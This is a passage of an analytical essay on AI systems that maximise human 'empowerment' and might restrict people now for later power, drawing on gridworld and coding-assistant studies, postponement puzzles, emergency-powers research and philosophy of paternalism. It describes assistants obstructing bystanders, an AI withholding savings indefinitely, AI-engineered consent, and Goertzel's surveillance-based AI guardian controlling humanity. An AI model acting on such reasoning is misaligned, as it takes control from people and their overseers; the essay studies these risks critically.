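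In the last row, the assistant that helped with the user's inferred goal kept freezing the bystander when she moved near the user. Yang and colleagues think it treated her movements as noise that interfered with the goal. The assistant that maximised the user's power had less reason to freeze her, because its calculation of that power already assumed that she moves at random. This benefit to the bystander was a side effect of that assumption, and it might disappear if the assistant modelled her more accurately.

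The assistant also harmed the bystander without freezing her. On one board, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them pushed some towards the bystander's goal, then moved onto the goal and stayed there for the rest of the run. On another, an assistant moved boxes away from the sides of the board to make a narrow gap, then stood in the gap until the user came that way. This second behaviour did not appear in every training run.

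Yang and colleagues also prove a general condition under which this kind of harm occurs. They compare the trained assistant with a reference, such as the assistant that moves at random, and look for actions that raise the user's expected total power and lower the bystander's. If the trained assistant takes such actions often enough that the bystander's losses from them exceed her gains elsewhere, she must have less power in total. The theorem does little more than add up gains and losses, but it shows that the harm depends on the assistant's choices as well as the layout of the board.

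The investment case has a similar structure. During the five restricted years, the woman is in the bystander's position, and afterwards she is in the user's. However, the AI in the investment case counts her early losses. Disempower-Grid is therefore evidence that assistants harm people their objective ignores, but weaker evidence about people it counts.

Disempower-Grid's closest example of an AI causing a loss that it does count is a test in which the assistant maximised the sum of both people's power. The user reached fewer goals even though the assistant took her power into account. It isn't certain that her power also fell, because the assistant was maximising power, not the number of goals reached.

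Yang and colleagues add up each person's power into one discounted total for the whole run, which also limits what the experiment can show about trades between present and later power. If an assistant had boxed the user in for a few steps to clear a better route for her, her total could still have risen, and this would have counted as a success. Plotting each person's power at each step would show whether this happened.

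The simulated people in these experiments also follow the shortest path to their goals and never react to what the assistant does to them. A real bystander would probably complain or switch the assistant off if it kept freezing them.

### Coding assistants that stop in time

The work closest to current AI products trains a language model to empower programmers. A coding assistant suggests the next piece of a program, and the programmer accepts or rejects it. These assistants often suggest too much. They guess at a design decision and write a long block of code based on that guess, and the programmer then has to find and fix what is wrong.

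Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained an assistant to write the predictable code and stop where the programmer has a real choice. They reason that a programmer typing routine code has little empowerment at that moment, because what she will type is easy to guess. If the assistant types it for her, she reaches the next real decision sooner.

Their method needs only existing programs written by people:

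1. Pick a random point in a program, and take the text before it as what the programmer has written so far.
2. Use a language model to estimate how likely the next words of the program are, given that text.
3. Extend the passage word by word for as long as the probability of the whole passage stays above a chosen threshold.
4. Train the assistant to suggest exactly that passage.

Suppose the threshold is 0.125, and the next three words have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9. Their combined probability is about 0.77, so the assistant learns to suggest all three. If the fourth word is the programmer's choice of method and has a probability of only 0.1, the combined probability falls to about 0.08, and the suggestion ends before that word.

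The method worked well in both tests. In one, a second language model played the programmer on a set of difficult coding problems, and it solved more than twice as many at the first attempt with the trained assistant as with the strongest alternative. In the other, 18 people tried the trained assistant and a strong conventional one, and 14 of them (78 per cent) preferred the trained one. It made 38 per cent fewer suggestions, people accepted its suggestions 31 per cent more often, and they deleted 26 per cent fewer of the characters they had accepted.

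The results are encouraging because a system built around empowerment returns control to the person sooner than the systems it was compared with. However, the study had only eighteen participants. Its preference and acceptance rates show that people found the suggestions useful, but they don't measure power.

The assistant also never calculates anyone's power. Instead, it uses a probability estimate that, as Ellis and colleagues show, gives an approximate upper limit on the empowerment of a passage under certain assumptions. But predictable code can still be important. If nearly all programmers store passwords in the same insecure way, that choice is predictable, and the assistant may learn to make it for the user. She can reject the suggestion but may not notice that there was a decision to make.

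Two features of the set-up prevent the assistant from making the trade in the investment case. It can only offer text, which the programmer can refuse, so it cannot take anything from her. Its objective also extends no further than the end of its own suggestion. An assistant whose objective covered years of her career might calculate that she would have more options in the long run if it refused to write code for her until she had learned to write it herself.

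## Would the promised power ever arrive?

In the investment case, the woman is assumed to have 4 bits from the sixth year on. A real AI could only predict that outcome. Its prediction might be wrong, it might keep finding reasons to wait, or it might never hand back what it took.

### Waiting one more year

Suppose the woman's savings grow only while the AI holds them, and each year of waiting raises the power she will have on release by 2 per cent. She has 1 bit of power while she waits. If the AI releases the savings today, her power rises to 3 bits, and if it waits a year, to about 3.06. Her power then stays at that level for ever. The table gives the plain sums at gamma = 0.99.

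| When the AI releases the savings | Her power afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 3 bits | 300 |
| After 10 years | 3.7 bits | 340 |
| After 50 years | 8.1 bits | 528 |
| After 100 years | 21.7 bits | 859 |
| Never | 1 bit | 100 |

For any release date the AI considers, a later one scores higher, because each year of waiting multiplies the human's power by 1.02 while discounting multiplies its weight by 0.99, a net gain of about 1%. There is therefore no best plan. Never releasing the savings scores worst of all, yet an AI that decides each year whether to wait another year will always wait, and so will never release them.

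The philosopher John Pollock posed the same puzzle in 1983, in a passage that Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints. He asked when one should drink EverBetter Wine, which keeps improving for ever. Economists had already met the problem in models of saving. In the 1960s, Tjalling Koopmans studied how a country should divide its output between consumption and investment for later generations. He found that a planner who gives those generations too much weight may have no optimal plan, because the country can improve on any plan to consume by investing a little longer.

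*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a related result about an agent's own power. Without discounting, an agent that can stay where it is never gains power by moving, because it could move later and reach the same states, and the delay would not reduce their value.

The example with the savings is extreme, though, because power here is a logarithm. Going from 3 bits to 21.7 means going from eight options to more than three million, and no ordinary investment does that for a person. Suppose instead that the number of her options doubles with every ten years of waiting, so that each year adds a tenth of a bit. Waiting then has an end. One more year costs her the difference between what she would have if released and the 1 bit she has now, and it adds g bits to every later year, which together weigh 99 at gamma = 0.99. The AI stops waiting when the cost catches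 up with the gain, after:

*99 − 2/g years*

With g at 0.1, the wait is 79 years, or 979 years at gamma = 0.999. So with ordinary growth the woman's wait is finite, but longer than she is likely to live.

Heitzig and Potham rule out endless postponement by assuming that every course of events in their model ends after finitely many steps. This assumption still allows a long wait, such as one of 79 years.

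### The debate about saving and spending

Jacob Cannell conceded to his commenters that an AI of this kind would favour saving over spending, and he suggested two ways around the problem.

Cannell proposed giving the AI the same discount rate as the person it serves, so that it would give up some later options for present ones. But he warned against taking this far, because his main argument needs a patient AI. The matching rate would probably also change over time. Cannell thinks that people discount the future mainly because they can't foresee it well, and that they will become more patient as they get better at foreseeing and steering it. If an AI holding a woman's savings improved her foresight, it would have to become more patient along with her, and would hold the savings for longer.

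His other proposal, using learned human values for the short term, assumes that short-term wants are much easier to model than long-term ones. That seems right, since it is easier to tell that someone would enjoy dinner tonight than to tell what she will want from her life. But the designers must still decide how much a good dinner counts against a permanent gain in power. If they give the dinner too little weight, the AI goes back to saving, and if they give it too much, the AI mostly guesses what people want, which empowerment was supposed to replace.

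Cannell also doubts that most spending gives up power. He says that money spent on an evening with friends buys social power, and that a submarine trip buys knowledge and a story to tell. He accepts that an expensive meal eaten alone at home does give up power, but thinks such cases will matter little to people in a far richer future, who could have any pleasure for free. He is right about much of what people buy, but an AI that approved of dinner with friends only because friends are useful would advise against it when they weren't.

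A commenter replied that someone still has to choose when the long term begins, and that this is hard because a near cut-off makes the AI short-sighted and a distant one makes it hoard. A cut-off at a fixed number of years causes odd behaviour around that date, and the commenter thought one that adjusted to circumstances would not be easy to build.

Cannell's answer was that death already sets a limit, because a person's power drops to nothing when she dies. This does help. If the woman has 50 years left to live and her options double with every ten years of waiting, an AI that doesn't discount will hold her savings for 15 years. But Cannell also expects a well-designed AI to work on greatly extending human life. If she had 500 years left, the AI would hold her savings for 240 of them.

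### Plans that look better than they are

Suppose that the AI compares twenty ways of investing the woman's savings, none of which would increase her power. Its forecasts of the permanent gain are right on average, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of half a bit. The AI picks the plan with the highest forecast, and the highest of the twenty forecasts is about 0.93 bits on average. That is nearly the whole bit promised in the investment case, and the break-even condition requires only about 0.10. So the AI takes her savings, and she loses 2 bits a year for five years with no later gain.

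Decision theorists call this the optimiser's curse. It can occur without bias or bad intentions, and it gets worse as the AI considers more plans. If the AI considered a hundred useless plans, the best would appear to add about 1.25 bits.

An AI with an accurate measure of how reliable its forecasts are can correct them by moving each one towards what similar plans have achieved. That works for things people have done many times, but nobody has a record of results for long restrictions that an AI imposes on someone for her own later benefit.

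How sure of success the AI has to be depends mainly on what happens if the plan fails. In the investment case at gamma = 0.99, leaving the woman alone scores 300 and a successful restriction scores about 385. If a failed plan returns her to 3 bits after the five years, it scores about 290. The AI then accepts the plan when 290 + 95p is more than 300, where p is the probability of success, so p has to be above about 10 per cent. If a failed plan leaves her at 1 bit for ever, it scores only 100. The AI then accepts when 100 + 285p is more than 300, so p has to be above about 70 per cent.

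| Her power for ever after a failed plan | Chance of success needed at gamma = 0.99 | At gamma = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 10% | 1% |
| 2 bits | 55% | 51% |
| 1 bit | 70% | 67% |
| 0 bits | 78% | 75% |

A patient AI would accept even a plan that it expected to fail 85 times in 100 if failure meant losing only the five years. If the failure were permanent, patience would make little difference, because the AI would give more weight to the permanent loss as well as to the permanent gain.

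These are the AI's own estimates, so an overconfident AI will accept trades that it should reject according to the table. Suppose a failure leaves her at 1 bit, and the AI puts the chance of success at 80 per cent when it is really 60. The AI will go ahead with a plan that is really worth about 271, when leaving her alone was worth 300.

In the danger case, the AI can also be wrong about the danger. Suppose rationing the water is sure to work, but the AI isn't sure the well will run dry. By the plain sum, rationing is better once the chance of a dry well is above about 4 per cent. If the AI's estimate is accurate and just above that, about 24 out of 25 women go through five lean years to prevent something that wasn't going to happen. The other woman keeps her farm, and many people would think that worthwhile if all 25 had agreed to it.

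Heitzig and Potham recommend soft maximisation partly because some actions will only seem to give people power, either because the AI's model is wrong or because the measure of power leaves out something important. Their AI takes each action with a probability proportional to 2^(beta × Q), where Q is the action's score in bits. An action that scores one bit higher than another is twice as likely to be taken when beta is 1, and about a thousand times as likely when beta is 10. A low beta stops the AI from always acting on its most exaggerated forecast. But it also spreads the AI's choices over everything it could do, and there may be many ways to restrict someone and only one way to leave her alone. If twenty ways of restricting her and leaving her alone all had the same score, the AI would leave her alone only one time in 21.

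Their objective also has a parameter, rho, that penalises uncertain outcomes. Where leaving the woman alone is the less uncertain choice, raising rho makes the AI require a higher chance of success before it intervenes. In the danger case, leaving her alone may be the more uncertain choice, and a higher rho would then push the AI towards rationing. Rho acts only on the uncertainty in the AI's model, so it doesn't correct for a model that is confidently wrong.

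Mistakes of this kind can also be hard to discover. Heitzig and Potham point out that a model used for decisions will sometimes have to make predictions that influence what they predict. If the AI takes over a woman's savings because it predicts she would waste them, nobody finds out what she would have done. Heitzig and Potham suggest asking the model counterfactual questions, which here would mean asking what she would do if the AI did not act on the answer. This removes the prediction's influence on what it predicts, but if the AI then takes over her savings, there is still no observation to check the prediction against.

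### Why would the AI give the power back?

Suppose the investment has worked and the five years are over. The AI now has the savings, and the woman has 1 bit of power, which isn't enough to make it return them. An AI that maximises the plain sum hasn't promised to return them either. In the sixth year it calculates again, and it returns the savings only if no other use of them scores higher. The date on which she is due to get 4 bits therefore depends on the AI's forecast of its own later decision.

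Cannell thinks it plausible that an AI devoted to human empowerment would eventually realise that people could make the best use of all its computing resources, hand them over, and have no further reason to exist. This would follow if keeping the resources no longer brought people any gain. But the examples of growing savings show that keeping resources can continue to bring a calculated gain for longer than a lifetime.

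The AI could perhaps bind itself in advance. Heitzig and Potham prove that, under certain conditions, a robot that has their objective and can make a binding commitment has reason to do so, because people can plan better if they know what it will do. They assume that the human is perfectly rational and that some way of binding the robot exists. The robot also commits to whatever it would have judged best without the commitment. So if it already planned to return the savings in the sixth year, the woman can now rely on that. If it planned to keep them for 79 years, she knows that too, but the commitment leaves her no better off.

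An AI that intended to return the power it had withheld from people might still fail to. Its developers might retrain it with a different objective, or someone else might gain control of it and keep the power for themselves. Heitzig and Potham suggest accounting for such failures by making the AI assume that in each period there is a small chance it will turn into an agent that acts at random, or even one that minimises people's power. They propose this to keep people from depending too much on the AI, but it would also affect how the AI weighs people's present control against their later power.

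Suppose that each year of the restriction carries the same small chance that the AI, or whoever controls it, decides to keep the savings permanently, leaving the woman at 1 bit. The table shows how large that chance can be before the trade lowers the plain sum at gamma = 0.99. Her power before and after the restriction is the same as in the investment case, and only the length of the restriction changes.

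| Length of the restriction | Chance of getting the power back that the trade needs | Highest acceptable risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 70% | 6.9% |
| 10 years | 74% | 3.0% |
| 20 years | 82% | 1.0% |
| 30 years | 90% | 0.3% |

If designers made the AI assume a risk of 5 per cent a year, it would turn down the ten-year restriction and still accept the five-year one. But nobody knows the right figure for an AI, and the AI's own estimate of how likely it is to break its promise deserves little trust.

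### What happens when governments take emergency powers

Governments that declare a state of emergency also take extra powers and say they will return them. Their record is only an analogy, because presidents have ambitions of their own and an AI that maximises human power might have none, although the company or state that controls it could.

Lührmann and Rooney's *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019) studied sixty democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 59 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The next version, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), put the figure at 75 per cent for the same number of countries and the same years. Lührmann and Rooney explain the method in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). Using data from the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), which collects the judgements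 of more than 3,000 country experts, they found 54 cases in which a democracy had declined substantially or broken down. They then combined these with two sets of records of declared emergencies and accounted for other influences such as economic development and inequality.

When a serious decline in democracy coincided with an emergency, 86 per cent of the democracies eventually collapsed. In Turkey, after the failed coup of 2016, the government used emergency decrees to jail more than 40,000 people and dismiss more than 140,000 from their jobs. Lührmann and Rooney also note that if the opposition then wins, the new leaders have less reason to restore the old rules while they are securing their own position. So a change of ruler may not return power to the people who lost it.

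The increases of 59 and 75 per cent are relative to a low risk. There were only 54 cases of substantial decline in about four decades, so even with these increases most democracies remain intact in most years. The method also can't show that emergencies cause the decline. The title of the 2019 version suggests that an emergency may be a symptom, and a leader who already wants to dismantle democracy has good reason to declare one. If the harm comes mostly from leaders who wanted to keep the power from the start, an AI without that wish might well return it. But if temporary powers become hard to give up whatever their holder first intended, a sincere AI is a worry too.

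The reason for the emergency also seems to matter. *Political Consequences of Natural Disasters* (Rydén, Povitkina and colleagues, 2024) covers 170 countries from 1960 to 2019. Democratic institutions got worse during emergencies declared over armed conflict or mass protest, didn't change during those declared over terrorism, and mostly improved during those declared over natural disasters. Countries scored about 0.22 higher on a 0-to-1 index of electoral democracy during natural-disaster emergencies. This is surprisingly large, since the score rose by only about 0.013 in years when at least one disaster struck, whether or not there was an emergency. Part of the difference probably reflects which governments declare such emergencies, and when. The paper describes its results for the other kinds of emergency but doesn't give the figures.

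Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions* finds a similar pattern in established democracies between 1973 and 2018, with no decline after natural disasters and some after emergencies caused by people inside the country. But *Climate Disasters Are Putting Democracies to the Test*, from the University of California research institute IGCC, reports that repeated natural disasters can erode democracy, mainly through emergency measures that governments find hard to reverse. These studies cover different countries and periods, so the disagreement about natural disasters remains open.

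It is also unclear whether emergency powers serve their stated purpose. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *Emergencies*, found that natural disasters of similar severity killed more people in countries whose constitutions gave the executive greater advantages in an emergency. They hadn't expected this, and think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext for gaining power. An AI that restricts someone to protect her could likewise leave her with neither the protection nor the promised power.

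Hungary's government has ruled under successive states of emergency since 2015, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* of its study of five countries. It justified them first by migration, then by COVID-19 and then by the war in Ukraine, and often used the powers for matters unrelated to the crisis. An AI that kept postponing the promised power because it found another good investment each time the last one matured would look much the same from the outside. The institute chose only stable democracies that had later declined, so the study can't show how often an emergency ends well. The institute acknowledges that many democracies have come through emergencies without breaking down.

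### Restrictions that do end

In two of the institute's five countries, people also got power back. During India's emergency in the mid-1970s, the government amended the constitution to limit the courts' power to review emergency declarations, but the country later reversed the amendment. In South Korea, President Yoon Suk-Yeol declared martial law in December 2024 and ordered soldiers to take over the National Assembly. Crowds gathered quickly, parliamentary staff resisted, and parts of the security forces hesitated. The attempt failed within a night, and Yoon later lost office. People could stop him because they hadn't yet lost the means to. Peltz similarly finds that governments are less likely to abuse emergency powers where the high court is independent and opposition parties can investigate them.

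Many everyday restrictions reliably end. A bank repays a five-year deposit on time, with the interest it promised. A patient under general anaesthetic can't choose anything for some hours, but almost always wakes up with all her options and better health. Parents make most of a child's decisions until the law ends that authority, usually at eighteen, whether or not they think the child is ready.

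The forecasts in these cases are good because they rest on a very large number of earlier ones. The restrictions end because someone other than the person in charge can enforce the end date: the depositor can sue the bank, other staff watch over the patient, and the law sets the age of majority. An AI's restrictions could have the same supports. A court could fix the end date in advance, a bank that the AI can't command could hold the savings, and the AI could start with restrictions of a few weeks to build up a record.

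The person affected could also easily check some of the AI's forecasts. In the danger case, the woman can measure the water in her well every month and see whether the level is falling, without the AI's permission or its model of the world.

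## Can it be right to restrict people now so that they are freer later?

Even if the AI's forecasts are right and it later returns the control it took, it may have been wrong to take it. Philosophers argued about this kind of question long before anyone considered letting a machine decide. Restricting a person's freedom for that person's own good is called paternalism. An intertemporal power trade is an unusual kind of paternalism because the good it promises is itself freedom. A remedy should block only the wrong trades, so its designers need some view of which trades are wrong.

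### Protecting a person's later choices

The debate usually starts from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others, never just for her own good. But he made an exception for people who sell themselves into slavery. He thought the law should refuse to enforce such a contract because the reason for leaving the seller alone is her liberty, and she gives up all later use of it.

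In *Paternalism* (1972), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin found part of this argument mistaken, because signing the contract is itself a free choice and the signer may be right that it serves her interests. He argued that the need to preserve her ability to choose later remains. From this he drew a principle he called very narrow, that paternalism is justified only "to preserve a wider range of freedom for the individual in ...".

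Taken alone, that principle seems to permit the investment case, since the woman ends up with more options. But Dworkin also asked what fully rational people would agree to in advance. He argued that since we all know we are sometimes ignorant, frightened or weak-willed, it would be prudent to let others step in under certain conditions, as a kind of insurance. He thought people would agree to this most readily for decisions that are dangerous, far-reaching and irreversible, especially those that destroy the ability to make further decisions. For decisions made in great distress, he preferred an enforced waiting period to a ban.

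He added two safeguards. Whoever proposes the restriction must prove the danger, and must use the least restrictive method that works, even if it costs much more. He based the standard of proof on the maxim about guilty and innocent defendants, saying it is better that two people ruin themselves than that one person unjustly loses her liberty. Read literally as odds, this allows interference only when ruin is more than twice as likely as not, a probability above about 67 per cent. In the danger case, where a farm's well may run dry, rationing the water is better by the plain discounted sum once that probability passes about 4 per cent.

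Dworkin also asked how much an activity matters to the person. A seat belt hardly affects a journey, whereas a ban on mountaineering could take away something central to a climber's life. He thought people have the right to take some risks, even very great ones. The plain sum includes neither consideration, and would stop a climber whose chance of dying was above about 1 in 300.

Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus paternalism*, defended Mill against this approach. He distinguished freedom, the opportunity to act on one's desires, from autonomy, the right to make voluntary choices about one's own life and to bear the consequences. A restriction may give a person more freedom later, but it always reduces her autonomy, because someone else has made the decision. Bits of power measure something close to freedom in Arneson's sense, so on his view no number of later bits would make up for the lost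 autonomy.

Dworkin's partial answer is that if deciding for oneself is what matters, then slavery and some addictions threaten the same thing that Arneson wants to protect. This works when the person would otherwise lose the ability to decide, but not in the investment case, where she would have kept making her own decisions with 3 bits forever.

### Fences, children and "unready" peoples

In an online debate about AI and empowerment, one participant pointed out that people accept many restrictions on their options, such as a fence at the top of the stairs, limits on the sale of dangerous drugs, and sockets that cover live wires. The other replied that these restrictions increase empowerment, since death or disability would take away far more of a person's options than the fence does.

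The first participant then asked whose judgement the AI should assume, since perfectly rational people wouldn't need the fence and it is very hard to model how real people go wrong. The reply was that the AI should use its own, better model of the world. It can predict the fall that the fence prevents, even though a small child doesn't know what the fence is for.

Most people would agree about the child. Dworkin's reason is that children lack some of the abilities that good decisions require. He also limited what parents may do, describing their restrictions as a wager that the child will later see the point of them. He called this "future-oriented consent". But if an AI predicted accidents, debts and illnesses better than any adult, the argument from the better model would also let it restrict every adult as a parent restricts a child.

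Mill extended the argument from children to whole peoples. *On Liberty* excludes societies he considered backward from its principle of liberty. He thought despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians", provided the ruler aimed to improve them and actually did so. In his view, the principle applied only once people could improve themselves through free and equal discussion. Mill had spent most of his working life at the East India Company, which ruled much of India.

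An AI built to maximise people's long-term power could make the same argument, that people should have less control now so that they become able to use more of it later. But the ruler decides when his subjects are ready, and he may benefit from never deciding that they are. British rule in India lasted another 88 years after Mill published *On Liberty*. Mill's requirement that the despotism actually bring improvement offers little protection, because nobody can check whether it has until the people have already lived under the despot.

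The American political philosopher John Rawls argued that a society may restrict liberty only for the sake of liberty. If everyone has less liberty, the restriction must strengthen the whole system of liberties that they share. If some have less than others, the arrangement must be acceptable to those who have less. He allowed that a poor or unstable society might sometimes fall short of equal liberty, but only if this helped bring about conditions in which everyone could enjoy it fully.

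One of Rawls's examples resembles the danger case. Suppose city-states that have always killed their prisoners of war agree to enslave them instead. Everyone risks capture, so the new rule may be less unjust than the old one. Rawls thought such an agreement could be defensible as a step forward but could never justify hereditary slavery.

Rawls was writing about basic liberties such as the vote and freedom of conscience, whereas empowerment, measured in bits, includes options of every kind. A person who loses the vote and becomes rich may have more bits than before, but under Rawls's rule the wealth doesn't make up for the lost vote.

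The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected to this strictness in a passage that a Pomona College handout quotes. He imagined someone at the bottom of a society just prosperous enough for the rule to apply, who would gladly give up political liberties for a better living. The rule forbids the exchange, though she is the person it should help most. Rawls had argued that as living conditions improve, people value further wealth less relative to liberty. That is probably true of most people but not everyone, and a rule against every such exchange would override those who want to make it.

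### A temporary AI guardian

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel applied the argument to the whole of humanity. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), he proposed an AI somewhat more intelligent than people that would have access to worldwide surveillance and control many robots. It would prevent the development of dangerous technologies while people worked out how to bring about a good "Singularity", the point when AI far surpasses human intelligence and transforms the world.

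He defended the restriction as protection against danger. He argued that nobody can halt technological progress, that small groups will be able to do more and more damage with fewer resources, and that people will become less able to monitor them. He also thought such a guardian would be much easier to build than an AI that could safely bring about the Singularity. He considered a permanent restriction undesirable, so the AI would have to give up control within 200 years.

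That last condition reflects a value Goertzel added, since an AI that maximised the plain sum would accept even a permanent restriction in the danger case. His later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also considers a guardian that would prevent the Singularity for ever. In the 2011 version, the guardian hands control to a more intelligent AI, so people would get their power back only if that AI gave it to them.

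According to the reference page *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that building a safe guardian would require solving most or all of the problems involved in building an AI that reliably shares human values. If so, a guardian could not give people more time to solve those problems, because they would need the solutions before switching it on. Goertzel thought it far easier to build an AI that stays roughly as it is than one that keeps its goals while improving itself radically. He may be right, but a guardian with control of the world would also have to interpret its goals correctly for two centuries, and he admitted he had no perfect solution to this.

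Goertzel considered the objection that someone might notice a fatal flaw just after the guardian took over, when nobody could undo it, and answered "Oops". The guardian would run for 200 years, so if people solved the hard problems after 20, they would have to wait another 180. He recommended patience. If they hadn't solved them by the end, they might start the guardian again. The proposal plainly fails Dworkin's test of the least restrictive method. Goertzel called it odious, but compared it to government, which he also thought odious and necessary. His argument therefore depends on there being no better realistic alternative, and he invited readers to suggest one.

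### Limits on what the AI itself may do

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued against trying to minimise the total number of rights violations. He called this approach a "utilitarianism of rights" and pointed out that it could require violating one person's rights to prevent several violations by others. He saw rights as "side constraints", which, as course notes from Pomona College explain, limit what anyone may do, whatever they are trying to achieve.

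Suppose an AI expects a swindler to take the savings of five women, and it can stop him only by taking a sixth woman's savings to pay for the investigation. An AI that minimised thefts would take her money. An AI under a side constraint against theft could ask her for the money or warn the five, but it could not take it. An AI that maximises total human power resembles the theft-minimising AI, because it counts its own taking of power as a loss that larger gains can outweigh.

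Nozick's main reason was that people are separate. When someone sacrifices one person for others, that person loses and other people gain, and no larger being exists who gains on balance. This reason is much weaker when the same woman loses now and gains later, as in the investment case. There Nozick has to rely on her right to decide what happens to her own life and property, which makes his position close to Arneson's.

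Critics have mostly attacked how absolute the constraints are. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) argues that Nozick's appeal to people's separateness may show that rights resist trade-offs "to some extent", but not that they resist them "entirely", however much is at stake. Nozick left open whether anyone may violate a constraint to avert a catastrophe. Goertzel had that situation in mind, so Nozick's theory gives less guidance about the AI Nanny than its general tone suggests.

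### Coercion in the name of a truer freedom

Isaiah Berlin's 1958 lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty" concerns a different danger, that a restriction no longer looks like one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* explains his distinction between the two kinds of liberty with the example of a driver whom nobody is forcing to go anywhere. She is free in the "negative" sense, which concerns how many options are open to her. But she is driving to a tobacconist because of a craving she would like to be rid of, and she will miss an important appointment as a result. She is unfree in the "positive" sense because she does not control her own life.

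Berlin (1969), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, described how this second idea can become an excuse for oppression. Someone divides a person into a higher, rational self and a lower self ruled by impulses, claims to know what the higher self wants, and concludes that forcing her to do it only carries out her own will. TheCollector's *Isaiah Berlin's Two Concepts of Liberty* quotes his description of an elite that "may exercise compulsion to rationalise the irrational section of society". Berlin accepted that coercing someone for her own good may sometimes benefit her and even widen her freedom, but he rejected the claim that it is not coercion because it is for her good.

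Heitzig and Potham's measure of power could lead an AI into this mistake. A long menu can lower a person's power by their measure, so an AI that cut a woman's menu from a hundred options to nineteen would record a gain in the same year and no loss to justify. The calculation may be correct, since people often choose better from a short list. But the woman has still lost eighty-one options without being asked, and an honest record would include that loss.

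Someone who cares about the driver may object that Berlin's warning leaves her without help against her craving. Dworkin thought that stopping a smoker who wants to quit but lacks the willpower helps her carry out her own goal, while stopping a contented smoker imposes someone else's goal on her. But he agreed with Berlin that nothing is gained by pretending that stopping her isn't interference.

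### Using present people for later ones

Some of the people an AI restricts will die before they gain the later power. If the woman in the investment case dies after five years and her daughter gets the 4 bits, the mother has served only as a means to her daughter's power. Immanuel Kant held that nobody may treat a person merely as a means, and many later philosophers agree. Berlin thought that the belief in a final solution to human problems had done more than any other to make people sacrifice individuals for great historical ideals.

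However, every generation gives up something for later ones. People pay taxes for sewers and schools that will outlast them, and cut emissions for the sake of people not yet born. These policies would be wrong too if present people should never lose anything for later ones. But taxpayers can still vote, protest and repeal the tax. An AI that took away those powers as well would impose a much greater loss.

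The objection also depends on what the later people would have without the restriction. In the investment case, the daughter would have had 3 bits anyway, so the mother gives up five years to improve a life that would already be comfortable. If the well runs dry, the daughter will have nothing, and she can't consent to that either. Goertzel could add that his guardian would also try to end involuntary death, and that if it succeeded, the people it restricted might live to see the restriction end.

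### When a person asks for the restriction

Odysseus ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas, because he knew the Sirens' song would make him want to steer towards them. Dworkin thought the crew were right to obey the earlier order. They were not replacing his judgement with their own, and he had asked them to guard against this change of mind. Arneson's objection doesn't apply either, since Odysseus made the decision himself.

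Odysseus knew which temptation he was about to face, and he needed the ropes only until the ship had passed the island. A woman who locks up her savings for five years knows much less about what she will face. If she wants to stop after two years, she may have lost patience, or she may have discovered that the plan was a bad one. In a passage on government intervention that Dworkin quotes, Mill thought people's judgement of their own interests deserves trust when it rests on present experience, and much less when they decide irrevocably about a distant future. After two years at 1 bit, she knows better than before what the restriction is like.

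The right to cancel protects her from that kind of mistake, and it means she loses hardly any power. If cancelling takes effect at once, she can still reach all eight of her old options by cancelling first, and the 1 bit in the consent case describes her year only if she chooses to leave the restriction in place. But she can also give in to a passing temptation. A short notice period, in the spirit of Dworkin's waiting periods, would help with this. If she had to give a month's notice, a bad mood would not undo the plan, though she would have to stay in a bad plan for one more month.

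A person's consent to a restriction gives permission for it. It is also evidence that the restriction is good for her, since people seldom agree to what they expect to hurt them. If the AI can influence her answer, both the permission and the evidence are weaker.

The better an AI becomes at obtaining a person's consent to restrictions, the weaker that consent is as evidence that a restriction would benefit her. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of the restrictions the AI proposes would benefit her. Without the AI's persuasion, she agrees to 80 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the bad ones, so a restriction she accepts has an 80 per cent chance of being good. If the AI argues so skilfully that she agrees to 95 per cent of the good ones and 85 per cent of the bad ones, that chance falls to about 53 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent chance before she answered.

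Later approval does not by itself justify a restriction, because the restriction may have produced the approval. Rawls imagined a psychological process that would convert two people of different religions to each other's faith against their wishes. Both would afterwards sincerely accept their new beliefs, yet he thought it would still be wrong to convert them. He therefore allowed overriding a person only when her reason has evidently failed, and required the decision to follow her own settled aims. A parent can rely on a child's later approval more safely than an AI system could, because the parent has less control over what the child comes to think.

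One safeguard is to check the request before acting on it. According to Arneson, the philosopher Joel Feinberg would let the state prevent conduct that harms only the person herself if it is substantially involuntary, or step in temporarily to find out whether it is. In the consent case, someone other than the AI would have to make sure that the woman understands the plan and that nobody has pressured her into it.

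### When a majority agrees for everyone

Groups sometimes want a restriction that no member can impose alone. Dworkin's example is a legal limit of forty hours on the working week. Each employee may want shorter hours but would be at a disadvantage if they worked less than the others, so the law gives them what they already want, and Dworkin didn't count it as paternalism. People might ask an AI to enforce a limit on fishing or on dangerous research for the same reason.

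When a group restricts itself, some members won't want the restriction. *On Liberty* begins with this problem. Earlier liberals had supposed that a nation governing itself needs no protection against its own will. Mill replied that "the people" who hold power are not the same people as those they rule, and that a majority may want to oppress a minority. Dworkin, facing the same problem, justified paternalistic laws in general by people's consent to a system of elected government that may protect their interests in limited ways. That consent can justify such laws only while people can still vote the government out.

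Goertzel's guardian would need even less agreement. It would avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of them in advance, but nobody would have to approve of an action. It might still take an action that 55 per cent of about eight billion people opposed, since those 4.4 billion people might not count as a strong majority. The guardian itself would estimate what people would think. Goertzel also considered the possibility that some party might set it up without asking everyone else's permission.

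### What each view says of the three cases

None of these writers discussed the three cases, so the verdicts in the table are inferences from their principles. The verdicts on the danger case are for the version in which the AI has told the woman about the well and she refuses the rationing.

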